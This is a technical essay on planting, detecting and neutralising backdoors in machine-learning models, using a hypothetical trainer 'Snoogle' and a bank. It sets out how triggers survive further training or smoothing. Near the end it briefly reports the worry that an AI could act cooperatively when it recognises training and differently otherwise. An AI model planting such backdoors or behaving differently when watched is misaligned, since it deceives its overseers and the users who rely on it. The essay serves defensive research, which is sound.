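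The theorem that nobody can detect the tampering is still correct. But a certifier that refuses to certify both the honest and the tampered model at this radius is right about both, so the construction gives no example of a robust model that a certifier can't tell from a fragile one. The bank also has less reason to care about the backdoor, because a standard robustness test would lead it to reject an honest model of this type too.

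The objection exposes a gap in the definition of a backdoor, which doesn't require the key to give its holder any advantage over outsiders. Suppose honest training produces models that anyone can attack by following the gradient. A trainer could then train a model honestly, use a copy of it as the backdoor key, and let *Activate* run the standard attack. Whenever the attack succeeds, this meets the definition, and no examiner could detect tampering because the model was trained honestly. It also counts as non-replicable, since an outsider gains nothing from seeing activated inputs that the ordinary attack doesn't already provide. The definition is only informative when honestly trained models resist outsiders, or when the definition also measures how much the key adds.

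The backdoor strength defined by Bogdanov and colleagues is such a measure, and it is exponentially large in their construction. This fully resolves the objection, but only for pairs of distant inputs with almost the same output, in networks that produce long lists of numbers instead of class labels.

It also doesn't restore the original argument about certification, because honestly trained models of this type contain such pairs too, and a certifier would be wrong to declare one free of them. The bank wants to confirm that nobody holds the key, but whether anyone does isn't a property of the weights.

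Choudhary and colleagues compare tampered image classifiers with noised copies of a pre-trained classifier. They count the copies as clean because nobody planted a trigger in them, though the copies may still have adversarial examples.

| Construction | Can the honest model be robust? | What the examiner sees | Can outsiders match the key holder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Yes | Answers only | Not if the honest model is robust |
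| Fourier features | Not at the backdoor's radius | All weights | Yes |
| Obfuscated network | Yes | All weights, in unreadable form | Not if the honest model is robust |
| Gaussian first layer | No, it contains matching pairs too | All weights | No |

### What one misclassified input reveals

Undetectability assumes an examiner who has only the model. The bank may later obtain an application that the model got wrong, perhaps from a customer who regrets using Snoogle's service, and that application can make the planted weakness detectable.

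If honest training always gives robust models, a single pair of nearby inputs that the model answers differently proves that it was not trained honestly. Anyone can check the pair by running the model twice. But if honestly trained models are fragile, the same pair proves very little, because an ordinary attacker could have found it without a planted weakness. The bank then needs evidence that only a planted weakness would leave.

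**The signature backdoor** leaves such evidence in every input that activates it. A bank that can read the model and recognises the signature check can run it on the suspicious application. A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key prepared the input, but not who added the check to the model. The bank could have added it after delivery, using its own keys, so it would also need a reliable record of the model that Snoogle delivered.

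A bank that can only query the model can still test whether the trigger is brittle. Changing any one bit of the signed input almost certainly invalidates the signature, and the model returns to its ordinary answer. Attacks like the one on the panda photograph combine about 150,000 small changes, so undoing one of them usually makes little difference. An answer is therefore suspicious if changing any single bit reverses it. A careful trainer could defeat this test by using an error-correcting code, which Goldwasser and colleagues note can make the trigger survive small changes.

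No efficient examiner can detect the Fourier-feature backdoor from the weights alone, but anyone who has one application both before and after activation can recover the key s. The bank can then multiply s by each weight vector and check whether the products are close to half-integers. In an honest model, the chance that one product lies within 0.01 of a half-integer is about 2%, so the chance that all the products for 1,000 weight vectors do is 0.02¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹.

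Logs that contain only activated inputs are less informative, because subtracting one activated input from another cancels s and leaves the difference between the two original applications. The most useful records come from customers who applied twice, first with the original form and then with the altered one. If two such customers made the same change, the bank has a candidate for s. The bank should ignore the sign when comparing changes, because subtracting s reverses the cosines just as well as adding it.

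Vardi and colleagues showed that honest training can produce networks in which one change reverses many answers. An ordinary attacker might therefore also reuse a single vector, so a repeated change does not by itself prove tampering. The half-integer test can distinguish a planted weakness from ordinary fragility.

An activated input might even stand out without a comparison. Because cosine features change so quickly, a model of this type can learn little about inputs far from its training data. A shift of length 20 probably moves an application well outside the region where the model's predictions have any basis. The bank could check for this by measuring each application's distance to the nearest training example.

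### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied in general whether a defender can recognise a trigger at the moment someone submits it. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
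3. The attacker chooses a tampered function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on x* but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger looks like an ordinary input, so the defender has to find something wrong in how the model treats it. The attacker isn't allowed to choose the trigger, because they could then take an honest function that has an odd exception and "tamper" with it by moving the exception to another input. The defender would have no way to tell which version came first.

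With unlimited computation, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − vε, up to a constant factor on vε, where v is the VC dimension of the class. It is never below 1/2, which guessing achieves. The defender learns a new function from the suspect model's outputs on random inputs, uses it to predict the output for the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the model's actual output. The defender repeats this with new random inputs and takes a majority vote.

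For example, if v = 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each vote can use about 200,000 random inputs. The chance that they include an input on which f and f* differ is at most about 20%, so most votes are based only on unaltered answers. The best prediction method errs on at most v/200,000, or 0.5%, of new inputs, and the proof by Christiano and colleagues gives the defender an overall error of about 1.5%. If ε were around 1/v, the attacker could win by choosing v points that the class can label in every possible way and reversing the answer on one of them, because the defender could not infer the original answer from the others.

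This defence is efficient whenever the class is efficiently learnable. Sometimes the defender can do much better by reading the model. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input bits until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If a tree has 1,000 leaves, a uniformly random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, about one in a million. If the tampered tree differs from the honest one on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, the depths of the leaves that the trigger reaches in the two trees must add up to at least 60. The honest depth is almost always below 30, in which case the tampered depth is above 30. The defender can therefore detect the trigger by running the tree once and counting the tests.

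Obfuscation rules out any efficient defence for general programs, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the proof, the honest model is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. The attacker replaces its key with a "punctured" key, which computes the function everywhere except at a trigger input x*, and writes the wrong answer for x* into the program. If the attacker had written in the right answer, the program would compute the same function as before, and obfuscation would hide the change. Someone who has only the punctured key can't tell the right answer from the wrong one, because the function's value at x* looks like a random bit. So the defender can't tell whether the answer is wrong, even when given x* and the full program.

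That proof needs a function whose correct answers nobody can predict without the key. The bank is usually better placed, because a loan officer or a second model can often judge what the answer should be. But the game tests whether triggers can be told from random inputs, not from ordinary adversarial examples. A second model may disagree with the first on both triggers and ordinary adversarial examples, so disagreement suggests an error but doesn't show that someone planted it.

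### Four proposed differences

Goldwasser and colleagues list four ways in which their backdoors differ from adversarial examples that arise naturally.

A backdoor can exist even if honest training leaves no adversarial examples. This claim holds for the signature backdoor when examiners can only submit queries, and for obfuscated networks. It fails if the honest models come with certificates that cover the backdoor's radius. The Fourier-feature construction doesn't support the claim because its honest models are fragile.

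**Anyone may be able to exploit natural adversarial examples, but a backdoor is meant to work only for the key holder.** The signature backdoor remains unusable to outsiders even after they have seen it in use. In the Fourier-feature construction, one before-and-after pair reveals the key, and outsiders can attack without it anyway. Garg and colleagues also constructed tasks in which natural adversarial examples exist but no efficient attacker can find them.

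**A trainer can prove that they ran the prescribed algorithm and still have planted a backdoor.** This is possible with the Fourier-feature backdoor, where the trainer tampers only with the random numbers, but not with the signature backdoor, because adding a signature check departs from the algorithm. Such a proof does little to distinguish backdoors from natural adversarial examples, which occur even when training is honest.

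**A backdoor needs a change of about d^ε for a small ε, instead of √d, but √d is only an upper limit on the usual distance to the nearest error.** For an image with 150,000 values, √d is about 387, while the change that made a classifier label a panda a gibbon had a length of about 0.007 × 387, or 2.7. In the Fourier-feature model, random shifts of length 1 are enough, while the backdoor's key has length 20. The comparison is more appropriate for the signature backdoor, which changes few coordinates, each slightly. If the honest model is robust at that radius, no natural adversarial example could succeed with such a change.

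## Making a model safe without detecting tampering

The bank doesn't need to know whether Snoogle planted a backdoor if it can make any backdoor useless. The crudest way is to throw the delivered model away and train a new one, which works however well Snoogle hid its tampering. Mitigation aims for the same protection with less work than retraining. The bank applies some procedure to every model it buys, honest or not, and uses only the result. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The theorems on undetectable backdoors don't rule out mitigation, because they concern procedures that decide whether a model has a backdoor.

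The bank can intervene while Snoogle trains the model, after delivery, or each time the model handles an application.

### Checking the training

With a cryptographic proof of computation, Snoogle could convince the bank that it ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. Checking the proof takes much less work than training, and a trainer who departed from the procedure would almost certainly fail the check. This rules out the signature backdoor but not the Fourier-feature backdoor, which needs only tampered random numbers.

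Goldwasser and colleagues, whose 2022 paper introduced Snoogle, therefore want the randomness certified as well, and they list three ways to do it. The bank can supply the random numbers, Snoogle can prove that it drew them correctly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly. In a typical joint protocol, each server commits to a number without showing it, then all of them reveal their numbers and add them modulo a fixed limit. If every server reveals its number, the total is random as long as at least one server chose its number at random, because the others committed to theirs before seeing it.

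Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training, according to the 2022 paper. A more serious limit is that the bank has to specify the training procedure. If it hires Snoogle for its expertise, Snoogle chooses the data and the training method, and can hide a trigger in those choices. Suppose Snoogle adds some mislabelled examples that all contain the same odd detail. Honest training on this data can produce a model with a backdoor, and the proof will still be valid. Verified training also doesn't prevent ordinary fragility, which arises even when training is honest.

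### Training the model further

After delivery, the bank could train the model a little more on its own data to try to disrupt any backdoor. Gradient descent changes each weight according to how much a tiny change in it would affect the loss, so a weight with no effect on the loss stays the same.

The signature backdoor can survive further training. The bank's own data almost never contains a valid signature, so the check comes out negative on every example. If the result passes through a ReLU neuron, which has zero slope for negative inputs, no weight inside the check affects the loss, so training leaves the check as Snoogle built it.

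Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more general persistence theorem. It concerns networks of threshold neurons, which output 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Anyone can rewrite such a network so that it computes the same function and every gradient is zero. The new network contains three copies of the old one, and a final neuron takes a majority vote by testing whether

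$$v_1+v_2+v_3\ \ge\ \tfrac32$$

where each v is the answer of one copy. Changing a single weight inside a copy can change at most that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The final neuron has slack as well. The three votes always agree, so its threshold could be anything between 0 and 3, and any one of its coefficients could fall from 1 to almost −1/2, without changing an answer. No single weight affects the output, so gradient descent never moves the network, whatever loss the bank computes from its answers. The rewriting roughly triples the network's size and adds one layer.

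This result has limited relevance to ordinary networks. Gradient descent barely works on any network of threshold neurons, because a tiny change in a weight almost never pushes a sum across its threshold. Ordinary networks use ReLU neurons and graded scores so that training has slopes to follow. The theorem also covers only changes to one weight at a time. It gives no guarantee if the bank adds random noise to all the weights at once, removes neurons, or penalises large weights during training. Anyone who reads the weights can also see the three identical copies.

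The signature-check argument is the more worrying of the two because it applies to ReLU networks and needs no unusual architecture. It is an open question whether a trainer can make the Fourier-feature backdoor survive further training.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

Randomised smoothing, which earlier served to certify a model, can also be applied to a model that the bank distrusts. Suppose the model h gives a score between −1 and 1. For each input x, let h̃(x) be the average score over many noisy copies, where σ is again the standard deviation of the noise. The immunisation theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues makes two statements about it:

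$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(y)|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{err}(\tilde h)\le \mathrm{err}(h)+2L\sigma\sqrt d$$

Here, err is the average distance from the true score, d is the number of coordinates, and L limits how fast the true score can change as the input moves.

The first statement holds for every h, however maliciously someone built it, because the clouds of noisy copies around two neighbouring inputs largely overlap. (One step in the published proof is wrong, since it drops a cross term, but the bound is true. A standard calculation even improves the constant from e√2, about 3.8, to about 0.8.)

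The second statement assumes that the true score changes slowly and that the inputs are spread evenly over some region. The noise typically moves an input by σ√d, which changes the true score by at most about Lσ√d, and the factor of 2 allows for the edges of the region. If these assumptions fail, h̃ loses accuracy but stays robust. The bank can measure the accuracy of h̃ on its own labelled applications before using it.

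Each application takes many runs, though the number doesn't depend on the size of the input. By the paper's bound, estimating h̃(x) to within 0.1 with 99.9% confidence takes about 1,500 runs, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 152,000.

The protection can be weak. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with L = d^(−3/4) and a model whose error is at most ε. With σ = ε·d^(1/4), the error at most triples, and an attacker has to flip on the order of √d bits to move the score by 1/4. But because of the constants, with ε = 0.1 even the improved bound guarantees protection against a single flipped bit only when the input has more than about a million bits.

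Smoothing fails if the trigger is larger than the noise. The Fourier-feature key had length 20 for inputs with a million coordinates. Even with the improved constant of 0.8, keeping its effect on the score below 1/4 requires a σ of about 64, and the second bound then allows an additional error of up to 128,000·L. If the coordinates are of about unit size, inputs have a length of about 1,000, and keeping the additional error below 0.1 would require the true score to vary by less than 0.002 over the whole data set. An attacker who knows σ can also use a larger shift, or protect a signature with an error-correcting code so that it survives the noise.

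Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out a different failure. Suppose Snoogle wants the bank to approve one particular friend. It can tamper with the model's answers throughout a wide region around the friend's application. Hardly any ordinary applications fall in that region, so the measured accuracy stays the same. But all the noisy copies of the friend's application fall inside it, so the average of the model's answers on them is wrong. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees similar answers for nearby inputs but correct answers only on average.

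### Recomputing an answer from ordinary inputs

The remedy in *Oblivious Defense* is to query the model only on inputs that individually look like ordinary data. A tampered model must give correct outputs on these inputs to pass an accuracy test. The idea comes from 1980s work on programs that correct themselves.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo one million but gives wrong results on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 58, we pick a random number u, say 400,000. We use the program to compute 27 + u, which is 400,027, and 58 − u, which is 600,058 after wrapping around. We then use it to add the two results, which gives 85. All three calls are correct with a probability of about 0.85³, or 61%. After 101 repetitions with new values of u, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time, and we never need to find out whether the program gives the wrong result for 27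 + 58 itself.

For a machine-learning model, suppose that Snoogle's model returns a credit score and that the true score is close to a linear function of the application. Along any straight line, a linear function changes at a constant rate. Two scores a₁ and a₂, at distances r₁ and r₂ from the application x* on the same side, therefore determine the score at x*:

$$\hat y=\frac{r_2a_1-r_1a_2}{r_2-r_1}$$

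If the model gives 7 at distance 0.5 from x* and 8 at distance 1, the score at x* should be 6. The bank uses 6 even if the model would give 9 there.

#### Choosing the two points

The trick with u doesn't carry over directly to applications. In modular arithmetic, 58 − u is as random as u because the numbers wrap around. Applications don't wrap around, so x* − u might not be a possible application, and an attacker who picks x* influences where x* − u falls.

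The bank instead draws the first point uniformly at random from the region of possible inputs, then picks a second point on the line from x* through the first. Suppose the region is a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, with x* at its centre. If the bank picked the second point uniformly along the line, half of these points would lie within distance 1/2 of the centre, in an inner ball that contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume. Snoogle could give false scores throughout the inner ball without any measurable loss of accuracy and spoil half of the calculations. The bank therefore has to pick the second point's distance r from x* with a density proportional to r⁹⁹, so that this point is also uniformly distributed over the ball. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a suitable distribution for the second point exists for every bounded convex region and every x*.

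A pair can still give a wrong result, either because the model is wrong at one of the points or because the points are too close together. So the bank repeats the calculation with different pairs and takes the median. If one pair in ten gives a wrong result, the median of 21 results is wrong with probability at most about one in 700,000.

#### What the method guarantees and costs

Security here means that the bank gets nearly the same answers whether or not Snoogle tampered with the model. Each true scoring rule has a fixed clean function that doesn't depend on the delivered model, and the recomputed score is within δ of that function's value on every input, including inputs chosen by an attacker. The bank needs no labelled data to recompute the score, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of coordinates.

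One condition is that the delivered model is accurate on nearly all inputs, which the bank can check with labelled examples. The other is that the ground truth has the right form, which the bank has to assume.

The main cost is precision. In 100 dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the two distances might be 0.98 and 0.99. Errors in the two scores can then grow by a factor of

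$$\frac{0.98+0.99}{0.99-0.98}=197$$

The theorem therefore requires the delivered scores to be within δ/(20d) of the truth on nearly all inputs. To get a final score within δ = 10 points of the truth in d = 100 dimensions, the delivered scores must be within 0.005 points. The saving is also modest for linear rules, because a bank can often learn a new rule from a few hundred labelled examples.

If the noise in the true labels is harmless, the bank can do somewhat better by comparing the model's scores with some fresh labels, estimating any systematic shift that Snoogle introduced and subtracting it. Errors then grow in proportion to d^0.9 instead of d. For 100 dimensions, that is a factor of about 63 instead of 100, up to constants. Snoogle can no longer push the average recomputed score up or down, but it can still make the score more variable.

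The same approach works for polynomials of degree k, using k + 1 points on a line. The saving is larger, since the number of examples needed to learn such a polynomial from scratch grows like d raised to a power proportional to k. But errors can grow by a factor of order (dk²)ᵏ, which is 160,000 for d = 100 and k = 2.

*Oblivious Defense* gives a method for building a new model when the inputs are bit strings and the answers are yes or no. Every function of a bit string is a weighted sum of parities, each of which is +1 or −1 depending on whether some set of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Suppose every nonzero weight in the true rule has size at least τ. If Snoogle's model has a small enough error rate, the parities with large weights in the model are exactly those with nonzero weights in the true rule. The bank can find these parities with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard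 method that only queries the model. It then estimates their weights from its own labelled data to build the new model, and discards Snoogle's.

This covers decision trees of depth log₂ d, on which the method runs in polynomial time. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such trees from random examples. However, the delivered model's error rate must be at most (τ/12)². Since τ is 2/d, Snoogle's model for 100-bit strings may be wrong on at most one input in 360,000.

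These methods work only if the correct answers have structure. If the answers were random, the bank could learn nothing about x* from the model's answers elsewhere, and would do just as well to learn from new examples. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also use a theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that no method that works for every distribution of inputs can do much better than learning from new examples. They assume evenly distributed inputs, which real loan applications are not, and a credit decision may be far from any simple polynomial. The cleaned model can also have ordinary adversarial examples, because by definition it only has to be accurate and free of Snoogle's influence.

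### Questioning one input at a time

The bank could also keep Snoogle's model and examine suspicious inputs individually. In the game by Christiano and colleagues described earlier, a defender has to say whether a given input is a planted trigger. When there are only two labels, recognizing a trigger amounts to mitigation, because a defender who knows that the model's answer is wrong also knows the right one.

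In the earlier defence, the defender trained a substitute on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then compared the two models' answers on the suspicious input. Christiano and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no new training. The defender picks a random function from the class, favouring those that rarely disagree with the suspect model, and compares its answer on the suspicious input with the suspect model's. The guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. Both methods replace an unusual function with a more typical one that mostly agrees with it.

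Both strategies require the trigger to be drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. A learned substitute is accurate on inputs that resemble its training data, as a random trigger does. But a dishonest customer can submit any form, and might choose one on which the substitute is unreliable. In *Oblivious Defense*, the attacker picks the input and nature picks the true rule. This model is closer to the case of Snoogle's customers. The attacker's freedom to pick the input may be why the paper's positive results need such strong assumptions about the true rule.

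Efficient learning is enough for an efficient defence, but it isn't necessary, at least when programs can consult a shared table of random bits. One example is a class of functions that each read their values from a different part of the table. These functions can't be learned efficiently from examples. If each function may also have one exception, written openly into its description, an attacker can use the exception to plant a trigger, but the defender can check whether the suspicious input is the one listed. Decision trees are a more natural example in which reading the model works better than learning.

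Reading a model doesn't always help, even without cryptography. Christiano and colleagues describe a formula that computes "xₙ and xₙ₋₁" correctly on every string of n bits except one, where the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1. Thomas Read found a way to write the formula so that every gate receives every possible pattern with probability at least 1/8 on a random input, which means this trigger doesn't produce an unusual pattern at any gate. In a simpler version, one part checks whether the first n − 1 bits are all 1, which a random input satisfies with probability 2^(−(n−1)), so the trigger stands out. A defender might therefore have to rewrite a model before inspecting it.

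The earlier proof with the punctured key showed that, for general programs, obfuscation defeats every efficient defender. The proof assumes the defender sees only the finished program. A defender who also had the original key could compute the right answer and spot the trigger at once, so records of how Snoogle built the model could make an otherwise infeasible defence easy.

Christiano and colleagues are interested in this partly because an AI system could become dangerous without a dishonest trainer. It might learn to behave cooperatively when it recognises signs of training and differently when they are missing. In that case, nobody would have picked the trigger at random. The researchers find defences based on learning unsatisfying, because similar learning would have produced the problem. They have more hope for defences that examine the model's internal mechanism, but note that few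 examples exist.

### When a safe answer also exposes the attack

A bank that recomputes scores can also detect bad answers. If the recomputed score is far from the one Snoogle's model gives, something is wrong with the model's answer on that input. This is compatible with undetectable backdoors, because the customer supplies the triggering input, which an examiner who has only the model would never find.

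*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves a general version of this for honest trainers. The trainer publishes a model, an attacker sends a batch of inputs, and the defender responds. A defence by detection must flag the batch whenever the model makes too many errors on it. A defence by mitigation may flag the batch or return its own answers, which must be mostly correct. Both must rarely flag ordinary data.

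For classification, a defender can turn a detector into a mitigator, or a mitigator into a detector, with little extra work. Given a detector, the defender returns the model's own answers together with the detector's flag. Given a mitigator, the defender compares the mitigator's answers with the model's and flags the batch if many of them differ. This comparison works because each input has only one correct label, so if the mitigator is right, a disagreement means the model is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser caution that the equivalence is less clear when the trainer is the attacker, as in Snoogle's case.

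It fails for generative tasks, where one question has many good answers. Two good models will usually write different letters to the same customer, so a detector that compared the letters would flag almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task where mitigation is possible but detection is not. It resembles the earlier task in which each question is a stage in a long calculation, but difficulty now depends on the amount of data. Answering questions up to level k takes on the order of k examples, and a valid answer to a question at level k is itself a question at level k + √k or higher.

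As before, the attacker feeds the model's answers back to it until it fails. If the model learned from K examples, a defender who draws about √K new ones can still answer. For a million training examples, that is on the order of a thousand. But encryption again hides the level of some questions, so no efficient detector can tell whether a question is too hard, even with polynomially many more examples than the trainer used. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data.

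The defender could just as well collect the extra thousand examples during training, as long as it keeps them out of the published model. The attacker would still know only what the published model can do.

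## How secure the underlying assumptions are

Most of the theorems on robust learning and undetectable backdoors assume that some better-studied problem is hard. In late 2026, AI systems refuted one of these assumptions and found a new attack on a close relative of another.

| Result | What it assumes | If the assumption fell |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-subspace task is hard to learn robustly | Nothing, but it covers only learners that work from averages | Nothing to refute, though other learners may succeed |
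| Some tasks have only slow robust classifiers | Functions that are hard on average, which exist by a counting argument | Nothing to refute, but the version with easily generated inputs needs one-way functions |
| Task with a trapdoor generator is hard to learn robustly | Squares modulo N are hard to recognise, so factoring must be hard | The hardness proof for this one task |
| Task with a secret function, signed inputs, signature backdoor | One-way functions | All three, along with most of cryptography |
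| Noisy-codeword task is hard to learn robustly | Parity with noise at a low noise rate, or learning with errors in the parallel version | The hardness proof for that version |
| Fourier-feature backdoor | Worst-case lattice problems, through continuous learning with errors | The proof that nobody can detect it |
| Random-ReLU backdoor | Planted clique, through sparse PCA | The proof that nobody can detect it |
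| Backdoors in obfuscated networks | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions | The proof that nobody can detect them |
| Backdoor in a Gaussian first layer | Nothing for hiding it, lattice problems for keeping outsiders from matching it | Only the key holder's advantage |
| Exact verification has no efficient algorithm | P differs from NP | An efficient exact verifier would exist |
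| Checking every linear region is close to optimal | The Exponential Time Hypothesis | It has fallen, and the bound has lost its proof |

If factoring, parity with noise or learning with errors is hard, then one-way functions exist, and if one-way functions exist, P differs from NP. A proof that P equals NP would therefore overturn every conditional result in the table, though an algorithm taking n⁵⁰ steps would change little in practice. A fast factoring algorithm would affect only one row. Degwekar and colleagues have already built a more robust version of that task from one-way functions.

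The existence of one-way functions is also the safest of the cryptographic assumptions, because it holds if any one of many unrelated candidates is secure. Degwekar and colleagues prove a converse theorem showing that, without one-way functions, no task with efficiently generated inputs could be hard to learn robustly in their sense.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm for formulas whose clauses have any fixed length. For n variables and m clauses, the running time is

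$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\cdot 2^{\,O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). An internal Claude model independently found a similar algorithm on October 16 with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies also produced versions that a computer can check. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since written an elementary proof of 18 pages, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports.

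For any c, the new exponent eventually drops below cn, but very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, it is about 0.97n for a million variables. It reaches n/2 only when n is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

The refutation matters most for fine-grained lower bounds, which estimate how long a problem takes instead of only ruling out polynomial time. Their proofs show that a faster algorithm for the problem would solve 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every c. Such an algorithm for 3-SAT now exists, so these proofs no longer rule out faster algorithms. For example, the hypothesis implied that the time needed to find k mutually connected nodes in a network of n nodes has an exponent of n that grows in proportion to k. The bound by Froese and colleagues on checking linear regions has also lost its proof, though Fortnow points out that such bounds may still be true. The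 other result by Froese and colleagues, that the exponent must grow with the number of inputs, relies on a weaker conjecture that the refutation leaves open.

NP-hardness is a different claim, namely that a polynomial-time verifier would give a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT. The new algorithm is far from polynomial time, so it does not weaken this claim.

The algorithm doesn't speed up verification either, because a verifier would first have to translate the network into a very large formula. A collision-avoidance network like those Katz and colleagues tested has 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. The formula needs a variable for almost every logic gate in the arithmetic, and multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes more than a thousand gates. The formula would therefore have over ten million variables, whereas trying every combination of active neurons takes at most 2³⁰⁰ linear programs.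 Fortnow gives a similar reason why the travelling salesman problem hasn't become easier.

The refutation narrows one assumption about robustness. Garg and colleagues kept their signatures short by assuming that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert. Inverting a function computed by s logic gates is a 3-SAT problem with roughly s variables. If s grows only in proportion to the input length, the new algorithm inverts the function in less than exponential time. Their assumption can still hold for functions that need a number of gates that grows faster than the input length.

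Theorists also have better reasons to believe that P differs from NP than to believe the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the more compelling reason is that an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. The other is that many people have looked for such an algorithm and failed. Conjectures about exact running times often lack comparable support. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three numbers on a list add up to zero, and it is known to be equivalent to similar conjectures for only about 15 to 20 problems.

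### Lattice problems and the post-quantum standards

Post-quantum cryptography is meant to resist quantum computers, which could factor large numbers efficiently. The US standards institute NIST has standardised two lattice-based methods, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use module lattices, whose defining matrix is a k × k grid of blocks. In each block, n numbers determine all n² entries, which makes keys much smaller.

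On November 30, 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, gives its running time as

$$n^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

up to polynomial factors. For fixed k this is quasi-polynomial, which means slightly more than polynomial. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded just before the paper appeared that the structured versions of learning with errors no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes Aaronson's later update, which stresses that the cost is also exponential in a polynomial of k. The practical effect may depend on whether anyone can improve that part.

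The backdoor theorems don't use module lattices. Regev's reduction applies to all lattices, and the samples in learning with errors are independent. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on either structured or unstructured systems. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. An efficient algorithm for all lattices would threaten both the standards and the Fourier-feature backdoor, but an attack that relies on the block structure of module lattices would threaten only the standards.

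Regev's reduction turns a solver for learning with errors into a *quantum* algorithm for lattice problems. If quantum computers could already solve those problems for all lattices, the reduction would no longer give a reason to think that learning with errors is hard for ordinary computers.

Researchers have also made some progress on the unstructured problem. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from \(n+o(n)\) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes 2 to the power of about n/ln ln n steps. The divisor ln ln n grows very slowly and is only 2.6 when n = 1,000,000. When the modulus is polynomial in n, the algorithm also requires errors smaller than any fixed power of n, whereas Regev's guarantee requires errors of at least about 2√n.

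The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also leads to slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote from Smart's prompts, finds no practical size at which these attacks would beat existing methods.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) describes flaws in the underlying mathematics that have always existed but pose no immediate threat to the public. The flaws don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and are unrelated to the lattice results of November 30. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws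 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported the next day that neither company will publish its methods.

The statement names no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the findings affect any row of the table. Both companies urge a faster switch to post-quantum methods, which suggests that the problem lies in older public-key cryptography. That could include factoring, though the statement doesn't mention it. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote earlier in 2026 that neural networks had not broken any standard cryptographic method and were not expected to, but that expectation is now hard to defend.

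The theorem about the signature backdoor would still hold if any particular signature scheme were broken, because it needs only one secure scheme to exist. A backdoor that has already been planted is less secure because it depends on the scheme it uses. If others later learn to break the scheme Snoogle used, anyone who can read the public key in the weights could forge signatures and use the backdoor. A bank that has kept the model could then show that the backdoor exists by activating it.

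Snoogle could switch to a post-quantum scheme, but its signatures would be longer. The shortest ML-DSA signatures are 19,360 bits (2,420 bytes) long, compared with 500 bits in the earlier example. Activating the backdoor in a photograph could then change about 19,000 of the 150,000 pixel values by one step each.

### Hardness at the size of a real model

The theorems describe what happens as a problem grows, but a real model has a fixed size, and the attack on module lattices shows how misleading a growth rate can be. With n = 256, as in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, n^(log n) is only 2⁶⁴. That formula leaves out very large factors, and CIRG estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even on the smallest versions of the two standards. Both standards also increase security by raising k while keeping n at 256, so the speed-up for large n does not apply directly. *Answering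 your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises people who already use these standards to do nothing for now.

Under the theorems' definition, a quasi-polynomial attack isn't efficient, since n^(log n) eventually exceeds every polynomial. A quasi-polynomial attack on planted clique has long been known. Fully connected groups of slightly more than 2 log₂ n nodes almost never arise by chance, so an examiner can detect a planted clique by searching for a group of that size. This attack is compatible with the planted clique conjecture, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms.

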